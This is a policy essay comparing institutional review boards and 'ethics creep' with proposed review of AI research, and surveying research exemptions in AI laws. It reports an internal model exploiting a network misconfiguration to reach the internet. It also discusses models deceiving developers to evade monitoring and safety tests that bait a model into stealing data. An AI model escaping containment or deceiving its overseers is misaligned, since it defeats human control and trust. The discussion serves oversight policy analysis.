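# Proportionate Review of AI Research and the Lessons of Institutional Review Boards

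## How research review works and what has been proposed for AI

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Universities and hospitals run these boards, which are usually called research ethics committees outside the United States. In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, the public administration scholar Sara Jordan (2019) counted 11,913 boards registered with the US government on 1 September 2019.

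A number of scholars and advocacy groups have proposed putting some AI research through comparable review. IRBs are the obvious precedent, but many researchers think that the boards delay useful studies and have expanded to cover harmless ones, a tendency the sociologist Kevin Haggerty named "ethics creep". The practical question for AI is whether reviewers could review only catastrophic-risk work, meaning research that could plausibly contribute to mass casualties or to loss of control over an AI system. Most AI projects could not plausibly contribute to either.

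### The abuses that led to the boards

The Nuremberg trials of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners produced an early code of research ethics, whose first requirement was the subject's voluntary consent. No committee enforced the code. Twenty years later, the American physician Henry Beecher described a series of medical experiments that still put patients at undue risk, usually without telling them.

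The Tuskegee study prompted legislation on the problem. For forty years the US Public Health Service observed the course of untreated syphilis in Black men in Alabama. Nobody outside the study evaluated it, Jordan notes, and the men had neither safeguards nor compensation. From 1975 the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and 2 grandchildren who had probably caught the disease through the men, according to *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), a statement by SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research protections.

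The National Research Act became law on 12 July 1974 and created a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. The commission met monthly for nearly four years, and its report, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*, came out in April 1979. The report names three principles: respect for persons, which is the basis for informed consent; beneficence, which requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits; and justice, which governs who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

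The federal health department's rules of May 1974 exempted no covered research, according to the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the department revised its rules in the early 1980s, and in 1991 fifteen other departments and agencies adopted a shared text, known as the Common Rule. The current version took effect for researchers in January 2019.

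### What a board decides and how an application gets there

The Common Rule covers research with human subjects that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. In 2017 the departments dropped a proposal to extend it to clinical trials without federal funding. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation that aims to contribute to generalizable knowledge. It defines a human subject as a living person whom the investigator studies through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses.

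Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board needs at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns lie outside science, and someone with no tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. To approve a study, it must find that risks to subjects are minimised and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It must also find that the selection of subjects is fair and that they will give informed consent, unless consent is waived. Where relevant, the board also considers data monitoring and privacy.

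An ordinary application starts with a protocol. The researcher sets out the purpose of the study, whom she will recruit and why, what she will ask of them, how she will obtain consent and what will happen to the data. The application then goes into one of three tiers:

- **Exempt** research falls outside most of the requirements because its only involvement of human subjects fits a listed category, such as anonymous surveys or comparisons of ordinary teaching methods.
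- **Expedited** review goes to the chair or to one or more experienced members, who can approve minimal-risk work on an HHS list but cannot reject it.
- **Full** review takes place at a meeting with a majority of the board present, and approval needs the votes of a majority of those in the room.

"Minimal risk" here means no more harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or in a routine examination. Small features of a design can move a study between tiers. Suppose a psychologist asks adults to divide a small sum of cash between themselves and someone else. If they agree beforehand and she keeps no names on the records, the study is exempt; the regulation lists almost exactly this case. The study loses that exemption if she misleads participants about its purpose without their advance permission.

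After review, the board sends the researcher its decision in writing. If it refuses approval, it must give reasons and a chance to respond. Once a study is approved, the researcher must report unexpected problems and get the board's agreement before changing the study, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard. If a study needed review by the full board, the board normally reviews it again at least once a year until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains. Jordan points out that researchers who skip the process risk a misconduct charge or the retraction of their papers.

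### Why most machine learning research never reaches a board

Very little of this applies to machine learning. A team that trains an image classifier on a standard benchmark, speeds up an optimiser, or proves a bound on generalisation error interacts with no living person and so has no human subjects in the legal sense. Secondary research on publicly available information about people is exempt even when the information identifies them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that private information that does not readily identify anyone falls outside the Common Rule altogether. AI studies do go to review boards when they recruit people, for instance to test whether a chatbot changes their opinions.

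Even then the board looks at only part of the risk. Under the Common Rule's clause on weighing risks and benefits, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The stated example is effects on public policy. In an experiment where a thousand paid adults argue with a persuasive chatbot, the board weighs their distress, their privacy and whether they agreed to any deception. It is not supposed to consider whether a government might later use the findings to write better propaganda.

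SACHRP reads the clause as a limit on causal distance. Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. Stigma on such families would follow directly from the study, so a board should consider it even if the relatives are not subjects. A later policy of putting those families under surveillance would depend on other people's decisions, so the board should not consider it. SACHRP says a harm can be "highly probable but causally remote", and it would exclude such secondary effects from review even when they are serious and common. This advice to HHS has no legal force of its own, but it carefully defines which harms a board should consider.

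There is a decent case for excluding the longer-term risks of new knowledge from board review. The Belmont Report gave the duty of recognising them to "members of the larger society", and a board that could veto studies for their political consequences would have alarming power over inquiry. The drawback is that nobody in particular is responsible for these risks. SACHRP acknowledges this problem for research on non-identifiable data, which can harm whole groups without ever coming before a board, and assigns joint responsibility to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors. Many worries about AI research concern what other people will do with a result, so the exclusion covers them almost by definition.

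### Review of academic projects for harm to society

Some proposals try to fill that gap for academic work. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, already in operation, requires applicants for certain university grants to address possible harms to society before they receive the money. Jordan, then at Virginia Tech, designed an AI research review committee that is closer to an IRB. It would judge risks to human well-being, animals, the living environment and national security. It would not review research methods, disputes about the overall value of AI, or basic research with only a hypothetical link to AI.

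Jordan assembled the committee from parts of existing ones. She took a short statement of principles on the Belmont model and formal assurances to a government office from IRBs, and a public register of projects from clinical trials. Animal care committees, which review experiments on animals, were her model for including expert members with real power, like the veterinarians on those committees, and a member who would speak "for" AI systems as they grow more capable. She based the overall structure on institutional biosafety committees, which date from the moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1974 and 1975. These committees sort organisms and toxins into four risk groups, review the more dangerous ones more closely, and refer the most serious experiments to the National Institutes of Health. Jordan liked the explicit categories because IRBs, working from vaguer notions of risk, can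 make very different demands of similar projects.

Her own four groups begin with game software that adapts to the player, which she treats as harmless. Group 2 includes autocorrect and diagnostic tools that may erode their users' skills. Group 3 has machines that bond emotionally with people, with a film as the example, and group 4 has self-replicating superintelligence beyond human control. The review she attached to them runs from nothing at all to a federal committee:

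| Review required | AI risk group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | None given | Classroom demonstrations on non-networked systems |
| Notice to the committee | 1 | Reverse engineering an existing system in a laboratory |
| Committee approval | 2 | First tests of certain learning algorithms, with no human or animal contact |
| Approval by the committee and an IRB or animal care committee, with federal advice | 2 and 3 | Pilot studies with healthy volunteers |
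| Committee review with federal advice on containment | 3 | Deploying a self-replicating system on a loosely controlled network |
| Committee and federal review | 3 and 4 | Deploying a system without a dependable off switch |

These requirements begin at too low a level of risk for anyone who wants ordinary work to proceed freely. Group 1 research still requires notice, even though by definition it threatens nobody. Autocorrect is in group 2, so on a plain reading a graduate student would need a committee's approval before trying a new text-prediction method. The psychologist's cash game, which has human participants, faces lighter requirements under the Common Rule. Jordan recognizes the danger in general terms, listing bureaucratic procedure, lost time and money, and researchers who flout the rules among the known hazards of review boards.

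### Review of frontier developers for catastrophic risk

The proposals of 2026 instead target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal oversight of these developers. The plan would cover only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI expects a handful of companies to qualify.

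Government examiners would ask whether each company's published safety framework was good enough and whether the company followed it. They would also test the models, including models that only the company's own staff use. The framework would have to address five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
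- harmful manipulation, including large influence operations
- autonomy, including misalignment and loss of control

ARI gives extra attention to automated research, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, because it fears that such research could move faster than any fixed cycle of review. Companies would file confidential figures every quarter, such as the share of computing power they devote to autonomous work and the share of its outputs that a human examines. They would file again within four business days of a material change. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

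None of this requires prior approval of each training run. ARI's model for examining safety practices is bank supervision, in which the Federal Reserve continuously monitors the largest institutions. Other proposals come closer to the prior approval that IRBs require. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the technology writer Ben Lorica (2026), an avowed sceptic of new regulation, discusses several of them, including independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinated slowdowns, and a duty to evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor. He finds that duty practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria. He is more critical of proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve the process that produces further improvements. He asks whether a coding agent improving a training pipeline would count, and doubts that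 a ban would prohibit anything in particular unless that question is answered. The same doubt would apply to a review board whose reviews were triggered by recursive self-improvement.

Some of the danger here is direct rather than long-range in SACHRP's sense. In September 2026, as Lorica recounts, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards. Harm from such an escape would come directly from the experiment, as it would with a leak at a biology laboratory. Jordan's preference for the biosafety committee looks sound on this point, even if her categories do not. An IRB would have had no authority over this work, since training a model in-house with private money involves neither human subjects nor a federal grant.

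### One body or two

A panel that reviews whether a hiring algorithm could entrench discrimination needs social scientists, ethicists and people from the affected communities. A grant application can trigger the review, and a wait of a few weeks is usually tolerable. Catastrophic-risk review needs people who can test whether a model helps with pathogens or tries to escape its sandbox, and they have to work within a company's security restrictions. Compute, spending or a measured capability would trigger this review. The reviewers would also have to keep up with research that changes too fast for an annual form.

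Jordan's ladder has one body review everything from autocorrect, near the bottom, to runaway superintelligence, at the top. Such a committee would see many cases like autocorrect and hardly any involving superintelligence, so its staff, forms and habits would probably come to suit the common cases. People who mostly review those cases would then hold powers that legislators had granted for the rare ones, such as stopping a project outright.

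A body set up only to prevent catastrophe can also expand beyond its original purpose. ARI's list of risks already includes harmful manipulation. ARI mainly means large influence operations, but the category overlaps with ordinary disputes about persuasion and politics. Under the plan, regulators could add new areas of risk but could never summarily remove one. However, the whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI also wants the regulator to adjust the compute threshold over time and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. After that change, a university laboratory with a small but very capable model would be exempt only because of the $100 million condition.

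## What ethics creep is and why boards expand

Kevin Haggerty drew his account of ethics creep from his own time on a Canadian research ethics board. In *Ethics Creep*, Haggerty (2004) argued that Canada's review system was expanding to new activities and institutions while also regulating more intensively the activities it already covered. For example, a board expands when it starts to review oral histories, and it intensifies its regulation when it insists on a signed form where a spoken agreement used to be enough.

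Haggerty traced the pattern by examining which projects needed a protocol, how boards understood "harm" and used informed consent, and their presumption that participants would stay anonymous. He also compared academics with journalists, who often gather the same knowledge by the same methods. A reporter and a sociologist might both interview a mayor about a housing scandal, but only the sociologist would need a board's permission, and the board might expect her to conceal the mayor's name. Haggerty concluded that the increasingly formal system was breaking the link between following the rules and acting ethically.

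After four years on the board, Haggerty (2005) reported in *Accommodating Ethical Review* that new members were routinely unfamiliar with the ethics guidelines and often knew little about research outside their own specialisms. He also reported that boards across Canada, and sometimes within one university, made contradictory decisions, some of them "patently absurd". He gave no count of these decisions, and he admitted that his sympathies lay with some of the system's fiercest critics.

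Outward growth is easier to document because it produces written rules. In Britain, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a public funder of social science, revised its ethics framework in 2010. Researchers could no longer argue that a project raised no unusual issues, and committees gained oversight of projects for their full duration, according to *The ESRC's 2010 Framework for Research Ethics*, a critique of the change. In the United States, Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues (2007) found in *Regulating Creativity* that IRB rules had reached a number of high schools. In one Tennessee school district, the rules apparently applied even to kindergarten pupils who entered the science fair.

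### Why boards expand

Several of Bledsoe's co-authors had sat on Northwestern University's IRB or worked for it, and they found no "convenient villains". Most board members are academics who give up their time out of goodwill, but nearly all the pressures on them push towards more review.

One pressure on boards to expand comes from how people assign blame. If a board approves a study and a participant dies, the victim is identifiable, and investigators will want to know who signed the approval. If a board blocks a study of a useful treatment, the patients who would have benefited probably never hear about it. Critics have tried to estimate the lives lost to such delays, but nobody holds a board member responsible for those deaths.

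Universities also fear the federal government. In his book *From Oversight to Overkill*, Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer who once served on Stanford's IRB, dates the worst of this fear to 1998. Members of Congress accused the federal office that polices the boards of being too soft. Its director, Gary Ellis, responded by suspending research or imposing lesser penalties at about a dozen leading institutions, often for trivial infractions. He penalised Duke University because its IRB had not properly documented whether enough members attended its meetings. He also penalised a university in Virginia after a man complained that researchers had violated his privacy by asking his relative for a family medical history.

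A suspension stopped hundreds or even thousands of studies at an institution, including those without faults. Teams could not enrol patients or analyse their data. Universities responded by hiring professional administrators to prevent suspensions. Whitney reports that the staff of Northwestern's IRB grew from two people in the late 1990s to forty-five in 2007. He writes that these administrators took the real power from the doctors and clergy on the boards, and that their main concern was to keep the university out of trouble.

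The result is defensive compliance, which is work that a board or university does mainly to protect itself from blame or sanction, whether or not it protects any participant. Careful attendance records at Duke would have satisfied an inspector without making any patient safer. University Affairs' *Beyond protection?* (2026), written by Canadian social scientists, describes a board that asked them to address the risk that a survey would "bore" the people taking it. In another Canadian case, described in University Affairs' *Research ethics*, a team already had approval to recruit college students through social media, but most of the colleges required a full application to their own boards if they were to put up a poster for the study. The poster would have involved the college without changing the risk to students.

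Researchers learn to go along with unnecessary controls. Bledsoe and colleagues describe social scientists who help create "legal rituals" for controlling risks that hardly exist, so that everyone can show regulation is taking place. This may be harmless in a single application, but it makes the paperwork a poor guide to which projects are dangerous.

Some of the expansion happened because university administrators chose to apply the federal rules to projects without federal funding. Mueller (2006), in *Mission Creeps In REBS*, points out that researchers gradually forgot this was a choice and came to believe that federal law required it. By then more than 170 American institutions had renegotiated their agreements with the government to separate funded and unfunded work again, though they could still review unfunded projects. A narrow legal mandate for AI review could spread in the same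 way if universities or companies found it simpler to put everything through one process.

Boards are also a convenient place to deal with an institution's other worries. Mueller, a psychologist at the University of Calgary, complains that institutions have added legal liability to the boards' deliberations and that campus ideologues have added a project's "social worth". *When Protection Becomes Prevention* reports that graduate students in a recent Canadian survey also thought the process put institutional liability ahead of meaningful ethical engagement. A board that can stop a project is an obvious tool for an administrator who fears bad publicity, though the students' view doesn't prove what boards intend.

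Even sensible reforms can enlarge the system. Haggerty agreed that board members needed more training and that researchers needed a better way to appeal, but he warned that compulsory training would put off volunteers and entrench university officials whose careers depended on the ethics bureaucracy. An appeals process would correct some absurd decisions but add another layer of procedure. Canada's national policy on research ethics grew by nearly a quarter in its 2022 update, to 288 pages, according to University Affairs.

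This expansion harms safety as well as research. The Illinois White Paper, which C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues released in 2005, criticised "mission creep" in IRBs. As Mueller summarises their argument, mission creep diverts resources and so dilutes the protection of participants. Reviewers have less time for drug trials, for example, when they also spend time on the risk that participants will be bored.

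### A model of the reviewer's incentives

A simple model shows how blame can distort decisions. Suppose a reviewer must approve or block a project that has probability p of causing harm. If she approves it and harm follows, she suffers a personal loss B from the blame. If she blocks a project that would have been safe, she suffers a much smaller loss b, perhaps an angry email from the researcher.

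Her expected loss is pB if she approves and (1 − p)b if she blocks. If she cares only about her own losses, she will object whenever pB is greater than (1 − p)b, or equivalently when p exceeds b/(B + b). With B = 1,000 and b = 1, she objects to any project with more than about a 0.1% chance of harm.

Society should instead weigh the project's value if it goes well, V, against the harm if it goes badly, H. Blocking the project is right when pH is greater than (1 − p)V, which is the same as p being greater than V/(H + V). The invented numbers below show what happens when the possible harm grows and the reviewer's incentives stay the same.

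| | Ordinary project | Catastrophic-risk project |
|---|---|---|
| Value if safe (V) | 50 | 50 |
| Harm if it goes wrong (H) | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Reviewer objects above | about 0.1% | about 0.1% |
| Society should object above | about 4.8% | about 0.0005% |

Suppose an ordinary project has a 1% chance of harm, an expected benefit of 49.5 and an expected harm of 10. Society should want it to go ahead, but the reviewer blocks it because her expected personal loss is 10 if she approves it and about 1 if she blocks it. Now suppose another project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Its expected harm is 1,000, about twenty times its expected benefit, yet the reviewer approves it because her expected loss from approval is only 0.1.

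The same reviewer is therefore too strict with ordinary work and too lenient with potentially catastrophic work. Her threshold matches society's only when B/b equals H/V, which would require B to be 20 for the ordinary project and 200,000 for the catastrophic one. Blame is unlikely to grow that much, because a reviewer's penalty is roughly capped at losing her job. Under rules that tell boards to ignore long-range effects, such as the Common Rule, B may be close to zero for some very large harms.

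The model leaves out a good deal. Many reviewers care about patients and about science, and the thought of mass casualties could frighten a reviewer far more than losing her job, so she might block anything labeled "catastrophic", however remote the danger. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.005% risk from a 0.0005% risk. Boards also usually ask for changes instead of rejecting projects, which makes objecting even easier for the reviewer and puts the burden on the researcher. Still, the model is a reason to doubt that a board known for being strict with surveys would be good at preventing disasters.

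### How strong the evidence is

Some scholars think the idea of creep is too simple. Guta, Nixon and Wilson (2013), in *Resisting the seduction of "ethics creep"*, studied how Canada's review system handled research that involves communities as partners. They found creep, but also that review was growing in some ways while facing constraints in others, and that the boards were themselves regulated. They used the philosopher Michel Foucault's term "repressive hypothesis" for creep, meaning a story of pure restriction that hides a more complicated use of power.

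Guta and colleagues' explanation is a useful correction to accounts that blame power-hungry committees. It fits the events of 1998, when pressure from Congress passed through a federal office to university administrators. It does less to help a researcher whose harmless project is stuck. But if they are right, changing a board's membership or telling it to be reasonable will achieve little while the institutions above it still punish every lapse.

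A more damaging charge is that the evidence consists of "anecdotal 'horror stories'". Boards rarely publish their deliberations, so outsiders mostly hear from people with a grievance. Wynn (2011) tested the charge in *Ethnographers’ Experiences of Institutional Ethics Oversight* with an online survey of researchers who study people by living or working among them. She received 315 responses, mostly from anthropologists.

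Respondents reported milder experiences than the horror stories suggest. Most (76%) said the committee had recommended no significant changes to their most recent application. A smaller majority (56%) agreed that review generally protects participants, and half disagreed that it was an unwarranted intrusion on their autonomy. Only a minority had a horror story of their own, although many could tell one about a colleague.

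The 20% of respondents whom committees had asked for major changes were much less happy. Of these, 52% thought the changes had made the research worse, while 12% thought they had helped. Only 8% believed the changes would protect participants, and 32% thought the changes would harm them. One researcher had wanted to get spoken consent from poor migrant women, who associated signed contracts with exploitation, but the committee's chair insisted that the women had a right to a signed form.

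These percentages come from perhaps fifty or sixty people, who were judging the committees that had reviewed their own work. Wynn recruited respondents partly through her own contacts and could not calculate a response rate. She also recognised that people with memorable experiences may have been keener to reply. Her survey is decent evidence that disastrous reviews are uncommon among ethnographers, but weaker evidence about how often the committees' changes do good.

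A count of rejected applications also leaves out research that people never propose. For a survey reported in University Affairs, Canadian social scientists emailed 4,625 faculty members and analysed responses from 620 people. *The Ethics Dilemma*, by Robson, Pulchny and Gallagher-Mackay, presents results from the same survey. According to University Affairs, 70% avoided work with "vulnerable" groups to escape delays, and 71% of faculty avoided setting assignments that involved data collection. The sample is self-selected, and the researchers concede that it may overrepresent negative views. Even if the true figures were half as large, counting rejections would miss much of the effect of review.

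The evidence for outward expansion is stronger than the evidence from either survey because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the boards. Wynn left Princeton for fieldwork in Egypt in the 1990s without seeking approval from a university committee, which was normal for anthropology students there. When she came back, students in the same department were getting committee approval before they started. This change does not show whether the expansion was a mistake.

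### When an extension is justified

Extending review to experiments like the Tuskegee study was plainly right, so growth alone does not make review unreasonable. Haggerty offered a better standard, under which review is reasonable if it serves an important social purpose that no less onerous measure could achieve. He doubted that social science review met either condition, and thought that ethics training for graduate students, accreditation for researchers, professional codes and broad exemptions might protect people just as well.

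The history of the boards suggests a further condition, that the trigger for review should be limited to risky projects from the start, because boards have little incentive to narrow it later. Two recent proposals show how these conditions work in practice.

#### The environmental cost of computing

Gold and Purves (2026), in *Pushing the Limits*, want university ethics committees to review research that uses a lot of computing power, on environmental grounds alone. They looked at 24 research-intensive British universities and found ethics policies for 22. Thirteen of those policies mentioned the environment, but they generally gave researchers little idea of when a computing project would need review. Gold and Purves would settle the matter with four yes-or-no questions. Does the project involve:

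- specialist hardware, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that researchers use to train AI models?
- cloud computing, for reasons of scale or convenience?
- algorithms that need more computing or storage than typical desktop software?
- services that rely on any of these, such as large language models?

A single "yes" would send the project to review. Reviewers would then apply seven criteria, which cover the volume of data, how long researchers will keep it, the supporting services, the expected carbon emissions and the reuse of equipment. The applicant would also have to show that no lower-resource or non-computing method was feasible, and that the project would use no more computing than it needed.

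This would be creep in both of Haggerty's senses. Committees would have to review nearly all of the machine learning research that now gets no ethics review, along with a historian's use of a chatbot to summarise letters. A student who ran a 300-watt GPU for ten hours would need a committee to look at the project, even though it would use three kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly as much as an electric oven uses in an hour or two. The criteria would also require reviewers to consider research methods. England's higher education regulator already tells universities in its guidance to keep research quality out of ethics review. Gold and Purves reply that the two are hard to separate, because poor research wastes resources.

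Gold and Purves have a point about the purpose, because the emissions are real and a researcher who rents a distant data centre may never see them. They also warn that broad criteria could create needless bureaucracy and erode researchers' trust in committees. They would let universities adjust the thresholds and vary the depth of review with the risk. They disclose that they both review applications for ethics committees at University College London and that Gold co-chairs one.

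The proposal fails on the other two conditions. A university could meter its own machines, set departmental budgets for computing and buy from cleaner data centres without having a committee review applications. The trigger also hardly separates large projects from small ones. Gold and Purves avoided a numerical threshold like the one in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used at least 10^25 floating-point operations. They object that a model just under the threshold is no different from one just over it, but this is true of almost any threshold, including a speed limit. A high numerical threshold exempts most researchers, whereas a question about GPUs brings in almost the whole field.

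#### Experiments on AI systems

Another proposal concerns harm to the AI systems that researchers experiment on. Some people think these systems are, or may become, moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If they are, researchers might wrong them by deceiving them, manipulating their internal states or putting them in distressing situations.

One tentative version of the idea adapts several IRB practices. A developer might let a model refuse a small share of experiments, perhaps 1%. Researchers could watch for signs of distress, tell the model afterwards if they deceived it, and record how they treated it. Developers have a strategic reason to do this as well as a moral one. They may someday want to make deals with AI systems whose goals conflict with their own, and those systems would have more reason to trust an offer from people with a record of honesty.

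This proposal is closer to the boards' original purpose than reviewing electricity use is, because it concerns harm to the subject of an experiment. But nobody knows whether AI models can be harmed, and the proposal describes current models as unlikely to be moral patients. It also states that the policy could be voluntary and internal to a company, and that immediate red tape for safety research would be bad. On those terms, the policy would burden researchers little, and it would be unfair to call it ethics creep.

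The spread of review to unfunded research shows how people can come to treat a voluntary practice as an obligation, and a funder or journal could speed this up by demanding proof of approval. Compulsory approval would burden safety researchers heavily, because they often need to deceive a model. For instance, they may give it a fake chance to steal data to see whether it does. A reviewer concerned with the model's welfare would have reason to object to this kind of test. In the incentive model, V would then include any catastrophe that the test could have helped to prevent, while the reviewer might still face only an angry email for blocking the test.

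## Research exemptions in AI laws and where they end

Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have already had to decide which AI research to leave alone. Their laws mostly require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report accidents. They do not make researchers wait for a committee's approval, so covering a harmless project by mistake costs less than it would under an IRB. Even so, anyone designing a stricter system would face the same choice of boundaries. The existing exemptions depend on four things:

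| Basis of exemption | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | EU: models built only for scientific research | Science can turn into product development |
| Stage | EU: work before a model is sold or put into service | Companies use models that they have not released |
| Actor | New York: universities doing academic research | A university's model can be as dangerous as a company's |
| Size | California, New York and Illinois: models below a computing threshold | Small projects can be dangerous |

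### Purpose and stage in the EU's AI Act

Under Article 2(6), the AI Act does not cover a system or model whose "sole purpose", both when its makers built it and when they put it into service, is scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts earlier work on any system or model, including tests, until it reaches the market or enters service. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, to a customer or for the provider's own use in the Union.

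The Act's recitals, introductory passages that help courts interpret the articles, explain the distinction. According to AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25*, the law should respect freedom of science, and product-oriented research is exempt only until the product reaches the market or enters service. Any other AI system that researchers use is still covered by the Act, so a commercial chatbot is not exempt just because a chemist uses it in her laboratory.

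The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, borrows a distinction between the two from the EU's chemicals regulation in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). Under that regulation, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or improves the process that makes it.

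Pistillo derives two tests from this, scale and purpose. Training a model in a laboratory to misbehave, so that researchers can study the failure, would count as science. So would most interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers. Making a company's GPUs run more efficiently would count as product development.

Pistillo admits that scale and purpose are both unreliable tests. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law sets no size limit on scientific research. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a team may devise a new learning method out of curiosity and its employer may then use it to build the next commercial model.

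### Size and actor in the American laws

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has no general research exemption. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning people or organisations that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

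The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
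- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Two definitions also protect research. Sharing a model with outsiders "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count as deployment, so an outside team can test an unreleased model before the developer publishes a transparency report. Developers must report a model that deceives them to evade their monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Safety researchers can therefore give a model a fake chance to steal data without reporting the result as an incident.

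SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that also applied only to large developers, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 still relies on size, but the legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

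The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers "to the extent that" they were engaging in academic research. A university that also sold access to its model could therefore have lost the exemption for that commercial work.

The legislature then rewrote the act. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill adopts California's thresholds and most of its definitions (New York State Senate, 2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments kept the exemption for academic research. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists another exception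 for Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share computing power.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same thresholds. Its definitions contain no university exemption, but unlike California's, they also exclude from deployment access given to outsiders mainly for "researching" the model. The law takes effect in January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and begin annual audits.

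The main federal bills of 2026, which for now matter less than the state laws, also rely on developer size. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would regulate frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, licensed outside organisations would assess "very large" frontier developers. After the November elections, the podcaster Rob Wiblin thought an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs, but that Congress would struggle to override a veto from President Trump.

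### Four hard cases

These are the likely results when the laws meet four awkward projects:

| Project | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university releases a model with open weights | Exemption may end on release | Exempt up to 10^26 operations | Exempt if academic research | Exempt up to 10^26 operations |
| A frontier developer funds an academic project | Exempt if science is the only purpose | Depends who trains the model, and its size | As California, with the university exemption | As California |
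| A company uses an unreleased model for AI research | Disputed | Large developers must manage and report risks | As California | As California, with the framework due in 2028 |
| A small laboratory fine-tunes an open model on hazardous biology | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |

#### Universities and open weights

When a university releases a model's weights, anyone can download and modify the model and use it for any purpose. Its "sole purpose" is then hard to describe as scientific, and Pistillo cites legal scholars who argue that the EU exemption no longer applies. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the legislators who drafted the Act did not have in mind the ordinary practice of publishing models alongside papers.

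The problem could affect modest projects. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission set 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold, as a rough sign that a text-generating model is general-purpose. The Act exempts providers of openly licensed models from some paperwork unless the models pose systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Recital 109 would exempt people who develop or use models for scientific research, though Pistillo doubts that a recital can widen the exemption in Article 2(6).

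The American laws cover few, if any, university models. If a university did train a model with more than 10^26 operations, its obligations would depend on its revenue and whether it is public or private, which have little to do with how dangerous the model is. Many research universities take in more than $500 million a year, so California could class one as a large developer. Illinois's law applies only to people and nongovernmental organisations, so it would cover a private university but arguably not a state one.

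New York's exemption is hard to defend for a model of this size. The model's weights would be just as useful to an attacker whether a professor or a company released them, and nobody could recall them afterward. The exemption is more reasonable for a model that stays on the university's own machines, where outsiders cannot copy it.

#### Academic work with company money

A research project funded by a company can still qualify for the EU exemption. Pistillo points out that the EU's data protection law explicitly counts privately funded research as scientific research. The project would lose the exemption if the company also wanted the model for a product.

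Whether the state laws apply depends on who trained the model. If a company gives a professor $2 million to train small models, the funding doesn't bring her or her university under the laws, because neither comes near the threshold. If the company instead lets her study how its unreleased frontier model represents chemical knowledge, its obligations depend more on each law's wording. In Illinois, this is plainly research access. In California and New York, the company would have to show that she was mainly helping to develop or evaluate the model, or else publish a transparency report by the time it gave her access.

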